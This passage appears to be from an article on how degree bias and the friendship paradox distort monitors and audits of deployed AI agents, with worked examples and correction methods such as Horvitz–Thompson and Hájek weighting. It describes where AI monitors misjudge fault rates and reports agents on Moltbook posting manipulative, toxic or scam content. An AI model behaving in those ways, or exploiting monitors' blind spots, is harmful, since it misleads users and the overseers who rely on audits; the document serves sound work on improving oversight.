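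A single monitor can see a misleading fault rate even when every agent has the same degree. Consider a hypothetical deployment of 100 agents with ten links each, in which ten agents are faulty and each faulty agent has eight of its links to other faulty agents. Only 20 links then join a faulty agent to a sound one. The 90 sound agents have 900 link ends, so on average they see a fault rate of 20/900, or 2.2%, while the faulty agents see 80%. The true rate is 10%, and link-based sampling would get it right on average. But the 20 links reach at most 20 sound agents, so at least 70 have no faulty neighbour, and a monitor placed on one of those would report a rate of zero.

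Lee and colleagues tested their model on about 300 people in the United States, Germany and South Korea, who estimated how common traits such as smoking were in their social circles and in their country. People whose circles were similar to themselves tended to overestimate the size of their own minority and underestimate minorities they did not belong to. However, people tended to overestimate very small minorities where the model predicted an underestimate. Lee and colleagues suggest this happens because a guess about something rare has more room to be too high than too low. A program that counts faults in a log would presumably avoid this guessing error, but its sample of neighbours would be just as unrepresentative.

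### What Twitter users saw

Lerman and colleagues assigned the active label themselves, but Twitter users choose which hashtags to use. In *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, 865 of the 1,153 hashtags, or three in four, were more common among the accounts that the average user followed than among users as a whole. The gap was largest for #ferguson. 3.1% of users had used it, but on average 12.1% of the accounts a user followed had, which made it look like the most popular hashtag.

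Some hashtags looked more common than they were, and others looked rarer. About 2% of users had used #nyc and a similar share had used #rt, but the average user saw a rate of 4.3% for #nyc and 0.8% for #rt. #oscars, one of the 20 most used hashtags, also looked rarer than it was, because the people using it had relatively few followers, and those followers spread their attention over many accounts.

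These overstatements are large, but they fall well short of a majority illusion. On average, 12.1% of the accounts a user followed had used #ferguson, so fewer than a quarter of users can have seen it from most of the accounts they followed. The sample was also unusual, because it began with 100 people who had discussed Californian ballot initiatives in 2012 and grew to 5,599 by adding the accounts they followed. The researchers could see whom these users followed, but not everyone who followed them.

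A little evidence comes from language models. Lee and Jo describe a simulation by Orlando and colleagues in which models played users of a social media platform, and friendship paradoxes emerged for both degree and other characteristics. But those models were imitating people, and the links may be quite different in a deployment where agents call tools and one another.

### Several monitors, one wrong answer

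These results suggest that an auditor who compares monitors on several platforms, rather than trusting one, could still be wrongly reassured when they agree, though the studies did not measure this. If the platforms all use the same few popular agents, the monitors will record the same hubs and make the same error.

Suppose 12 platforms each have a monitor. Every platform uses the same eight popular agents and 12 local agents that no other platform uses, which makes 8 + 144 = 152 agents in all. Six of the popular agents are faulty and none of the local ones are, so the true prevalence is 3.9%. Each monitor sees the 20 agents on its own platform, finds six of them faulty and reports 30%. All 12 monitors therefore report the same rate, which is almost eight times the true one.

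Averaging the reports shrinks only the error particular to each monitor, not the error they all share. In the Twitter study, asking more followers what they saw would have reduced the random error of the estimate but left its bias equal to the link-based error.

In this example, the auditor can find the true rate if the monitors share the names of the agents they inspected. The auditor merges the 12 lists and counts each agent once, which gives 6/152. This works because the monitors together reach every agent in the deployment.

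An agent that several monitors see is likely to have a high degree. Lee and Jo give a formula, due to McGail and Feld, for the average degree of a unit that several randomly chosen observers have in common, and this average rises with each additional observer. In the population of 1,000 agents, busy agents make up 10% of all agents, 74% of those at the end of a random link, and 99% of those that two randomly placed monitors both see. If all 39 faulty agents are busy, the fault rates in these three groups are 3.9%, 28.7% and 38.7%. An auditor who trusts only the cases that two monitors have both inspected would therefore be choosing the least representative agents.

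In a study of Twitter, *Qualities and Inequalities in Online Social Networks*, Momeni and Rabbat (2016) found friendship paradoxes affecting up to 90% of users or more, and argue that a small, well-connected minority was not the only cause. They attribute the paradoxes to a nested hierarchy, in which users at many levels have better-connected accounts above them. If AI deployments have a similar structure, monitors could still share an error after the auditor removes the largest hubs and compares what remains.

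Where faulty agents cluster together, a monitor inside the cluster will report a much higher rate than one outside it, and the auditor can at least tell from the disagreement that position matters. Lee and colleagues simulated people who averaged their own impression with their neighbours'. This improved the estimates when links ran mainly between unlike people, but made little difference when neighbours were similar. By analogy, a second monitor on a similar platform with similar customers adds little. The auditor would learn more from a monitor whose agents hardly overlap with the first monitor's, or from even a small random sample drawn from a full register.

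## How audits of deployed AI reach their samples

Auditors of deployed AI systems mostly work from whatever records they can get, which depends on who they are. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own teams have full access, regulators may be able to review its logs, and outside researchers can usually only submit inputs and examine outputs. Those researchers learn how the system responds to their own inputs, which are not a sample of the deployment. To find out how often a behaviour occurs in real use, an auditor needs records of that use, and each kind of record over-represents different units.

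| Source of the sample | Chance of inclusion is proportional to | Over-represented |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's log of tool calls | An agent's number of tool calls | Agents that do long, many-step jobs |
| A log of conversations | A user's number of conversations | Frequent users |
| A panel of users | Nothing, for users (all equal); roughly its number of users, for an agent | Widely used agents |
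| One tool's log | An agent's number of calls to that tool | Agents built around that tool |
| Links from agent to agent | An agent's number of links in the direction followed | Hubs |

These proportions hold when the sample is a small part of the records. In a large sample, the busiest units are almost certain to appear at least once, so only their number of appearances stays proportional to their activity.

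### Logs of tool calls

The best-documented case is Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which drew 998,481 tool calls at random from the company's public API, the interface through which customers build Claude into their own software. An agent that needs 500 calls to finish a job is 100 times as likely to supply any given draw as an agent that needs five. Anthropic acknowledges that deployments with many sequential calls, such as software engineering work with repeated file edits, are over-represented. The sample therefore reflects each kind of deployment's share of tool calls, which may differ from its share of all deployments.

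Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering. If each software deployment made five times as many calls as each other deployment, software would account for half of all calls but only one in six deployments. The factor of five is an assumption, and measuring it would require knowing how many calls each deployment makes. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. It can evidently tell customers apart, since it drops groups of similar actions that come from too few customers. It could perhaps weight by customer, but one customer may run many agents.

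The study's safety figures are also shares of calls. According to Anthropic, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Readers can't tell from a random sample of unlinked calls how many jobs include an irreversible step. In an extreme case, if every job took 125 calls and ended with one email to a customer that couldn't be taken back, only 0.8% of calls would be irreversible even though every job included an irreversible step.

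The error could run the other way for human involvement. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. If half of all jobs are simple and take 5 calls each, and half are complex and take 50, the average job has human involvement in 77% of its calls. A sample of calls would give 69%, understating how closely people supervise the average job, because ten in every eleven calls belong to complex jobs. Separately, Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, which pushes the estimate up.

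Anthropic can link requests into whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, so it can count sessions or turns instead of calls. But such a study covers only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

### Logs of conversations

For their main sample in *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) drew about 1.1 million conversations uniformly and took one message from each. This favours users with many conversations but under-represents messages from long conversations. A message in a 50-message conversation had one-fiftieth the chance of being chosen that a message on its own had. If a chatbot tends to misbehave late in long conversations, this design will find fewer cases than a random draw of messages would. Chatterji and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the total number of messages sent each day, which corrects for differences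 between days but, as they describe it, not for differences between long and short conversations on the same day.

They also drew two samples from a group of about 130,000 users. One has 1.58 million messages, about 12 per user, and weights each user by the number of messages they sent. The other takes at most six messages from each user. In the first sample, someone who sent 600 messages has 100 times the weight of someone who sent six, while in the second they have the same weight. The cap does not quite make users equal, because someone who sent one message still counts a sixth as much as someone who sent six or more. To weight everyone equally, an analyst would calculate the rate for each user and then average those rates.

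Computing the same rate in both samples would directly test whether heavy users behave differently from light ones. Chatterji and colleagues used the samples mainly to compare occupations and levels of education. A blog post, *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), quotes their finding that 57% of messages from people in computer-related occupations were for work, compared with 40% from people in non-professional ones, and that the share rose from 37% among users without a bachelor's degree to 48% among those with some graduate education. These results give one figure per group rather than one per sample, so they can't show whether the two designs give different results.

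Indirect evidence suggests that oversampling heavy users would not greatly change estimates of how much use is for work. People who signed up for ChatGPT earlier have consistently sent more messages per day than those who joined later, but the share of non-work messages among the earliest group followed the share among all users very closely over time. Heavy and light users who signed up at the same time could still differ, and similar mixes of work and leisure may not indicate similar rates of the rarer behaviours that an auditor cares about more.

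### When one message is enough to count a user

OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The wording suggests that a single such message in the week is enough to count a user. If so, the gap would appear even if everyone sent the same number of messages, so it need not be a degree effect in which affected users send unusually few messages.

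To see why, let u be the share of users who show signs and f the share of those users' messages that do. Let r be the mean number of messages from affected users divided by the mean for all users, which is the ratio μ₁/μ from the link-based formula. Then

share of messages = u × r × f.

OpenAI's figures imply that r × f is about one seventh, but r and f can't be calculated separately from them, so we can't tell whether affected users send more or fewer messages than average. If they send an average number, about 14% of their messages show signs. If they send three times the average, about 5% do, and if they send a third of the average, about 43% do.

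Chatterji and colleagues report that about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If that average still held when OpenAI published its figures in October, affected users each sent roughly four messages a week that showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI rounded both percentages, so the true number could be from about two to six. This estimate helps an auditor decide how many messages to read per user, but the auditor still would not know how many other messages those users sent.

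OpenAI's other two pairs of figures have the same problem. Possible emotional reliance on the chatbot appeared among 0.15% of weekly users and in 0.03% of messages. The figures for suicide were 0.15% and 0.05%, but their definitions also differ. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

### Panels of users

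A panel starts from a list of people, so a light user can have the same chance of selection as a heavy one. If the auditor uses the panel to study agents, the chance of reaching each agent depends on what the auditor records. If the auditor lists every agent that each panel member used, an agent's weight is its number of users. If the auditor records just one agent per member, this is neighbour-based sampling.

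A panel and a log can disagree for reasons other than the log over-representing heavy users. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of workers with measures that other researchers had built from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot conversations. The four measures of which job tasks people use AI for agreed poorly, with every pairwise correlation below 0.4. Bick and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from how the classifiers assign conversations to tasks. The classifiers work from the text, usually without the user's occupation, so they tend to assign conversations to a few generic tasks, however evenly users are sampled.

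The mix of users on a platform matters too. Economists have used conversation logs to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, and Yin and Ogut (2026) tested how much the choice of log affects the results. With everything else held the same, switching platforms changed the estimated effect on employment since ChatGPT's release by a factor of 1.9. Data from the consumer and business versions of one company's product gave effects with opposite signs. When they reweighted the data to match each occupation's share of US employment, the estimates shrank by 42% to 93%. An occupation's weight in a log depends both on how many of its members use the platform and on how much each of them uses it, so these differences are only partly a degree effect in the strict sense.

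### Logs from one platform or tool

An auditor with one platform's log can mistake a peculiarity of the platform for a fact about AI use. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, while an earlier study found that 33% of work-related Claude conversations did. They think the gap is partly because the two products attract different users. The Claude figure also excludes conversations that couldn't be related to a job. In the same ChatGPT data, technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of messages to around 5% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding agents. If so, programming's share of the chat log could fall even if people used AI for more programming overall.

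A tool's own log is even narrower. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools through this standard. The operator of a server that searches legal databases could log every call the server receives. A random sample of those calls would over-represent agents that search often, and it could not include agents that used only a rival service.

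Researchers without such logs usually start from public registries of MCP servers. A uniform draw from a registry gives every listed server the same chance of selection, so servers that nobody uses count as much as servers that thousands of agents rely on. Many listed servers are unused. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 8,656 (49.1%) of 17,630 entries from several registries were valid. The rest were abandoned projects, placeholders or otherwise unusable. If valid servers had a security flaw twice as often as invalid ones, the rate among all entries would be about three-quarters of the rate among valid servers.

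To correct for this, a researcher would weight each server by its use, but good usage figures are scarce. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers and has download counts for 3,854 of the servers, about one in five. A download records an installation, so an agent that installs a tool once and calls it 10,000 times counts the same as one that installs it and never calls it. The counts also miss remote servers and copies installed from private mirrors. Tools for IT work made up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery, a marketplace for MCP servers. If Smithery's figures are closer to real use, weighting by downloads would halve the share of all other tools, from 20% to 10%.

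Other measures of popularity are no closer to a count of calls. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a security study of 6,137 MCP servers, most servers had between 0 and 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars show how many people marked a project as interesting, which is only loosely related to how often agents use it. The largest collection, in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), has 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces. These were extracted from source code, so they show which tools agents could call. An auditor would need records of calls to find out which of those tools have a high degree.

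### Links from agent to agent

Much better data on degree come from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that launched in late January 2026. Agents post and comment there, mostly following instructions their owners wrote, although people can also post through agents' accounts. Because the comments are public, researchers could count how many other agents each agent had replied to or received replies from.

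Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied Moltbook's first three and a half days. Among 5,981 agents, the average agent received replies from 11.7 others and replied to 11.7 others. These averages are equal because every reply has a sender and a recipient. The median agent, however, received replies from 6 others and replied to only one. A monitor that picks random links and inspects the agents that sent the replies will therefore repeatedly reach a small group of prolific repliers. Inspecting the recipients instead will give a less lopsided sample. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also reports a broader spread for links sent than for links received.

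Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, built a network of 14,067 agents from 12 days of comments on Moltbook. One agent had commented on posts by 3,473 others, while the most popular author had received comments from 423. Their published counts imply an average of about 7.7 links in each direction. If only the most prolific commenter misbehaved, the true prevalence would be 0.007%, but a monitor that followed random links back to the commenter would find misbehaviour in 3.2% of its draws, about 450 times the true rate. If only the most popular author misbehaved and the monitor followed links to the author, it would find misbehaviour at about 55 times the true rate. These are upper limits for this network, and nothing suggests that misbehaviour on Moltbook comes close to them.

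Degree also depends heavily on how researchers collect the data and what they count. The mean is 4.2 in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) and 19.0 in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), where the median is 5 and the maximum 16,879. Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, so they missed links to the most popular posts and probably underestimated the degree of the agents who wrote them. In *MoltGraph* (2026), the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of all engagement but only 10–12% of links, depending on the network. An auditor who sampled in proportion to engagement would sample this group more than twice as often as one who sampled links, even on the same platform in the same month.

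Hubs on Moltbook tend to link to agents with few links. Holtz measured a correlation of −0.21 between the degrees of linked agents, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* reports −0.185. Both are weaker than the −0.35 in the simulated networks where most nodes could see an active majority, but also negative. Moltbook therefore has uneven degrees and hubs that many agents with few links can see, which are two of the conditions that strengthened the majority illusion in simulations by Lerman and colleagues. The third condition is that hubs show the behaviour more often than other agents do.

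### Do busier users and agents behave differently?

In Claude Code, more experienced users auto-approve more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission each time, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. In a hypothetical population of 90 users with 20 sessions each, who auto-approve 20% of the time, and 10 users with 750 sessions each, who auto-approve 40% of the time, the average over users is 22%. But the 10 experienced users account for 7,500 of the 9,300 sessions, so the average over sessions is 36%. Using the session average to estimate the user average would overstate it by a factor of about 1.6.

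This calculation probably exaggerates the gap. Anthropic measured what people do once they have reached a given number of sessions, and someone at their 750th session presumably auto-approved less often when they were new. If such users auto-approved in 30% of all their sessions so far, the average over sessions would fall to 28% and the average over users to 21%. An auditor could also misread the direction of the risk, because a sample that favours experienced users would overstate both how often people let Claude work unsupervised and how often they step in. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

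Expertise has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude took about five actions in response to a typical novice prompt and about 12 in response to a typical expert prompt. Success could be confirmed from the transcript, for example by passing tests, in 15% of novice sessions and 28–33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. If half of all sessions were novice sessions at 15% and half were expert sessions at 33%, with equal numbers of prompts, the success rate over sessions would be 24%. Picking actions at random and checking whether their sessions succeeded would give 28%. A sample of actions would therefore somewhat overstate how often sessions succeed.

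These are differences in how people use a tool. The closest evidence on misconduct by agents themselves comes from Moltbook. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to label about 2.5 million posts and comments, and found that 27.6% were toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten of the 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of the harmful items. This suggests, but does not clearly show, that busy agents behave worse and that a random sample of posts and comments greatly overstates how badly the average agent behaves.

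But the average author's share of harmful items was 28.7%, slightly higher than the share among all items. Counting items instead of authors therefore gives an overstatement factor of about 0.96, a very small error. The published figures for the ten authors help explain why. Together they wrote about 276,000 items, or 11% of the total, and about half of these were harmful. The harmful share of everyone else's items was 24.7%, below the average author's 28.7%, so the more prolific of the remaining authors must have had somewhat lower harmful shares than the less prolific ones. This roughly offsets the ten authors' high share. One of the ten had a below-average harmful share of 23.6% and made the list by writing about 56,000 items.

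One reason for caution about the 28.7% is that the same set of averages includes a mean of 78.65 harmful items per author, while dividing the total harmful items by the number of authors gives only 22.6. Perhaps some of the averages cover a smaller group of authors. If the 28.7% is one of them, the close match between the two rates may be a coincidence.

In 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), two accounts clearly did shift the rate. The study's classifier marked 18.28% of 228,684 Moltbook posts as harmful. The two accounts, out of about 39,500, published 7,179 posts in two spam campaigns, including 4,999 in one minute. If the classifier marked all of those as harmful, the rate without them would be 15.6%. The study's classifier, dates and mix of content differ from those of Zerhoudi and colleagues, so the gap between 18.28% and 27.6% is not evidence about sampling.

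Whether an audit counts posts or accounts can also change which kind of misconduct looks most common. Among the posts that 10a Labs classified as malicious, scams offering automated trading signals made up 6.13%, or about 207 posts, and two accounts wrote all of them. Cryptocurrency scam links made up 3.32%, or about 112 posts, but came from 112 accounts. A moderator deciding what to filter would start with the trading signals, but the links matter far more for estimating how many agents are running scams.

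Both Moltbook studies relate misconduct to how much an account posts, which is the relevant degree for a monitor that samples posts. For a monitor that follows replies from agent to agent, the relevant degree is the number of connections, and an agent can post thousands of times without anyone replying. No measurement of how misconduct varies with an agent's number of connections has turned up, either for Moltbook or for the agents that use MCP servers, so it is a guess whether an audit that follows links between agents overestimates or underestimates misconduct.

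Researchers could measure the relationship on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues have used the site's comments to count how often agents reply to one another and to label harmful content. Researchers could combine the two to find the mean degree of agents that post harmful content, then divide it by the mean degree of all agents to get the overstatement factor. Measuring the relationship for MCP servers would be harder because researchers would first need to count the calls each server receives.

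## Correcting the estimate when the chance of inclusion is known

An auditor who knows how likely each unit was to enter the sample can remove the degree bias by giving less weight to the units that were easier to reach. If the monitor was 25 times as likely to draw one agent as another, the first should count for one twenty-fifth as much. This is called *inverse-probability weighting*. Most surveys use weights, according to *Trends and directions in sample survey theory and methods* (Rao and Lohr, 2025). The method requires known chances of inclusion, and estimating them is a separate problem.

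### Three estimators

The most general version of this correction comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of unit i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the unit shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of units with the behaviour is the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the distinct units in the sample. Dividing this by N, the number of units in the deployment, gives the estimated prevalence. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, describe the weight 1/πᵢ as the number of units a sampled unit represents, so an agent with a 5% chance of inclusion represents 20 agents, including itself.

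The proof that this works takes two lines. Let Iᵢ be 1 if unit i enters the sample and 0 otherwise, so that the average of Iᵢ over all possible samples is πᵢ. Then, summing over every unit in the deployment,

estimate = Σ Iᵢyᵢ / πᵢ,

average estimate = Σ πᵢyᵢ / πᵢ = Σ yᵢ.

The proof doesn't use the degrees, so the estimate is right on average however uneven they are and however strongly they correlate with the behaviour. The proof does require every πᵢ to be correct and above zero.

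The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator (1943) is for sampling with replacement, where the monitor makes m independent draws and may draw the same unit more than once. It averages yᵢ/pᵢ over all m draws, including repeats, where pᵢ is the chance that a single draw picks unit i. The expected value of yᵢ/pᵢ on each draw is Σ pᵢ × yᵢ/pᵢ = Σ yᵢ, so this estimator is also unbiased. In link-based sampling, pᵢ is the unit's degree divided by the sum of all degrees.

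Both estimators produce a count, which the auditor can turn into a prevalence only by knowing N. The Hájek estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

estimated prevalence = Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ).

Any constant in the weights cancels, so an auditor who has sampled by links can weight each agent by one divided by its degree, without knowing the number of agents or links in the deployment.

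| Estimator | What the auditor needs to know | Repeated draws of one unit | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen–Hurwitz | Each sampled unit's chance per draw, and N | Count every time | None |
| Horvitz–Thompson | Each sampled unit's chance of entering the sample at all, and N | Count once | None |
| Hájek | Either of those chances, up to a constant | Depends on which chance the auditor uses | Small in large samples |

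The Hájek estimator is slightly biased because it is a ratio, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) shows that the bias shrinks in proportion to the expected sample size. The bias is zero if all units have the same chance of selection or the same outcome, but it could be large if the weights and the outcome are strongly correlated.

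In return, the Hájek estimate protects the auditor against absurd results. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) gives an example with ten units, one of which has an inclusion probability of 1 in 100,000. If that unit is sampled, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the mean jumps from 0.8 to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate ends up close to 1, because the huge weight enters both the top and the bottom of the fraction. A Hájek estimate always stays within the range of the units' values, so it can never put a prevalence above 100% (*Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization*, 2020). It also usually varies less from sample to sample than the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, though not always, according to *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026).

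### Correcting the thousand-agent sample

In the earlier population of 1,000 agents, 30 of the 100 busy agents (50 links each) and 9 of the 900 quiet ones (2 links each) are faulty. The true fault rate is 3.9%, but link-based sampling gives an estimate of 22.3%.

Suppose the monitor makes 200 link-based draws and checks the agent behind each one. On average, about 147 draws reach busy agents, 44.1 of them faulty, and 53 reach quiet agents, 0.53 of them faulty. With weights of 1/50 and 1/2, the Hájek estimate from these average counts is

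(44.1 × 0.02 + 0.53 × 0.5) / (147.1 × 0.02 + 52.9 × 0.5) = 1.147 / 29.41 = 3.9%.

The figure of 0.53 faulty quiet agents is an average, and any single audit draws a whole number of them. About 59% of audits would draw none and estimate a prevalence of around 3.0%. About 31% would draw exactly one and estimate around 4.7%, and the rest would draw two or more and estimate 6.4% or higher. Each faulty quiet agent drawn raises the estimate by 1.7 percentage points, as much as 25 draws of faulty busy agents.

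The usual summary of this cost is the *effective sample size*, for which the statistician Leslie Kish gave the formula

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each draw. Here it comes to about 65. The auditor has made 200 inspections and, by this measure, has about as much information as 65 equally weighted ones would provide.

That measure can be badly wrong for a particular behaviour. If faults were unrelated to degree, the 200 weighted draws would have a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.4 percentage points, the same as a uniform sample of 65 agents. But most of the faulty agents in this example are busy, so the monitor encounters many of them, and the standard error is only about 1.35 points. A uniform sample of 200 agents would have a similar standard error, 1.37 points. If all 39 faulty agents were quiet, the standard error of the weighted draws would be 2.5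 points.

Dobi and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulation of Pinterest's system, which samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a power of a risk score. Raising the power from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, even though the effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of items sampled. At a power of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. When they made the risk score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63% while the effective sample size hardly changed, because the sample contained fewer violating items. Pinterest's dashboards therefore show the number of violations found alongside the effective sample size. An auditor of AI agents could also report how many of the faulty agents in the sample had low degrees.

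The Hájek estimator's own bias is negligible in the thousand-agent example, at about 0.04 points. The Hájek estimator usually varies less than the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, but not in this example, where an auditor who knew N and used Hansen–Hurwitz would have a standard error of 1.29 points.

### Agents that the monitor draws more than once

There are only 100 busy agents, so 147 draws of busy agents must include many repeats. On average, the 200 draws reach about 77 different busy agents and 51 different quiet ones.

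The auditor can count every draw and weight it by one over degree, as in the calculation above. This doesn't require inspecting the same agent again, since the auditor can just enter the earlier finding a second time. Alternatively, the auditor can list each agent once and weight it by its chance of appearing at all in m draws, which Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives as

πᵢ = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ.

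With 200 draws, a busy agent has a 77% chance of appearing on the list and a quiet one has a 5.7% chance. The busy agent is therefore only 13.5 times as likely to appear on the list, although it is 25 times as likely to be picked in any single draw.

An auditor who deletes the duplicates and then weights by one over degree will wrongly estimate a prevalence of about 2.6%. The weights correct for a 25-fold over-representation of busy agents, but deleting the duplicates has already removed nearly half of that over-representation.

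The two correct methods are both right on average, but they can give quite different answers from the same draws. In an example from Penn State, three farms grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, and a surveyor makes two draws in which the farms have chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Over all possible samples, the Hansen–Hurwitz and Horvitz–Thompson estimates both average 42, the true total, but their variances are 34.67 and 146.46. If the surveyor draws the second farm twice, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate is 6/0.2 = 30, while the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 6/0.36 = 16.7. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator does well here because each farm's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its wheat, so any one farm gives a decent estimate of the total. That proportionality isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary behaviour, and Penn State doesn't say which estimator is better in general.

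### Standard errors and intervals

With the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, the auditor can estimate the variance directly from how much yᵢ/pᵢ varies between draws. Estimating the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator also requires the probability that each pair of sampled units would both enter the sample. Strief and Meeden say that these joint probabilities can be impossible to compute in practice, so analysts often use an approximation. For the ratio form with repeated draws, Dobi and colleagues subtract the estimated prevalence from each yᵢ, divide by pᵢ, and calculate the variance from the spread of the results.

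These formulas can fail when the estimate depends heavily on a few units with large weights. In the most common outcome of the thousand-agent audit, the sample has 44 draws of faulty busy agents and none of faulty quiet ones. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimate is then 3.0% with an estimated standard error of 0.4 points, giving a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 3.8%, which misses the true rate of 3.9%. The interval is too narrow because the sample contains no evidence that quiet agents can be faulty. Over many repeated audits, only about 65% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The Hájek interval for the same draws is 1.9% to 4.1%, which just includes the true rate.

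Pinterest also uses the bootstrap, redrawing many samples from the day's actual sample to measure how much the estimate varies. It flags any day on which a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate. This guards against an estimate that is too high because of one unlucky draw. It can't help with the 3.0% audit, because that sample included no faulty quiet agent, so no redrawn sample could include one.

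If every unit has an automated label, the auditor can add up those labels, check a random sample by hand, and use inverse-probability weights only to estimate the total error in the labels. Farahi and Vashistha (2026), in *Don't Match the Noise*, use this idea to compare probability distributions when most measurements are noisy. They prove that their correction is exactly unbiased when the checked units are a simple random sample, and extend it to unequal probabilities that the analyst knows. In their simulations, the correction did better than the checked sample alone when the noise was moderate, but once the noise was about as large as the signal, it mostly added variance and did worse.

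Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, tested estimators of this kind in a pilot that used pools of 4,000 artificial records and repeated each audit 1,000 times. The pilot simulated a company that wants to know which product improvement its customers would value but sees only what their AI agents chose. In one deliberately difficult scenario, the true answer shifted while the visible records stayed the same. With 100 expected audits, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.9% of runs when every record had the same chance of inspection, but in only 88.9% when the sampling policy favoured records resembling those on which past predictions had been wrong. The typical error was also larger under that policy, at 0.066 compared with 0.058 under equal-chance sampling.

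Unequal probabilities were not enough to cause the problem, because another unequal policy, designed to be robust to such shifts, had 93.4% coverage and the smallest error of the three. The pilot is only indirect evidence about degree bias, because its probabilities were based on past errors rather than numbers of links, and it estimated a difference in value between two product changes rather than a prevalence. But it shows that an unbiased estimator can have intervals that miss the true value about twice as often as they should, at a sample size a human reviewer could plausibly manage. Gupta also tried more conservative intervals, which contained the true value in every run but were often too wide to be informative.

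### Trimming the largest weights

Analysts often cap the weights when estimates are unstable. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of consumer panels simulated by AI, raises any weight below the 1st percentile to that level and lowers any weight above the 99th to that level. This adds a small bias but greatly reduces variance.

Trimming brings back some of the bias that the weights were there to remove. In the thousand-agent audit, an untrimmed quiet agent has 25 times the weight of a busy one. Lowering that ratio raises the effective sample size, but it also moves the average estimate back towards the uncorrected 22.3%:

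| Weight of a quiet agent relative to a busy one | Effective sample size | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (no trimming) | 65 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 84 | 7.3% |
| 5 | 115 | 11.4% |
| 1 (no weighting) | 200 | 22.3% |

Trimming to a ratio of 10 adds 3.4 percentage points of bias to an estimate whose standard error was only 1.35 points, which makes the estimate much less accurate. If all 39 faulty agents were quiet, trimming would help slightly. The average estimate would be 3.4%, only half a point too low, and the typical total error would fall from 2.5 points to about 2.3. Whether trimming helps therefore depends on the correlation between degree and behaviour, which the auditor is unlikely to know in advance.

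Trimming at the 99th percentile would do nothing here, because over a quarter of the draws share the largest weight. It is better suited to samples in which a few units have extreme weights. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) bounds the bias from trimming in terms of how much weight lies beyond the cut-offs, and shows that the bias disappears if the cut-offs widen without limit as the sample grows.

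A high effective sample size after trimming is not evidence that the weighting has worked. In *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026), capping the top 5% of weights raised the effective sample size from 0.5% of the sample to 93.5%. The weighting was supposed to reduce the difference in average rank from 2.42 standard deviations to less than 0.1, but the difference was still 2.20 afterwards. The weights in that study were estimated with a model. An auditor who knows the true probabilities starts with better weights, but could easily be reassured by the same statistic after trimming too much.

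### Weights have to match the route

One over degree is the right weight only for link-based sampling. It is easily misapplied to neighbour-based sampling, because in both cases the monitor follows a link and inspects whatever is at the end.

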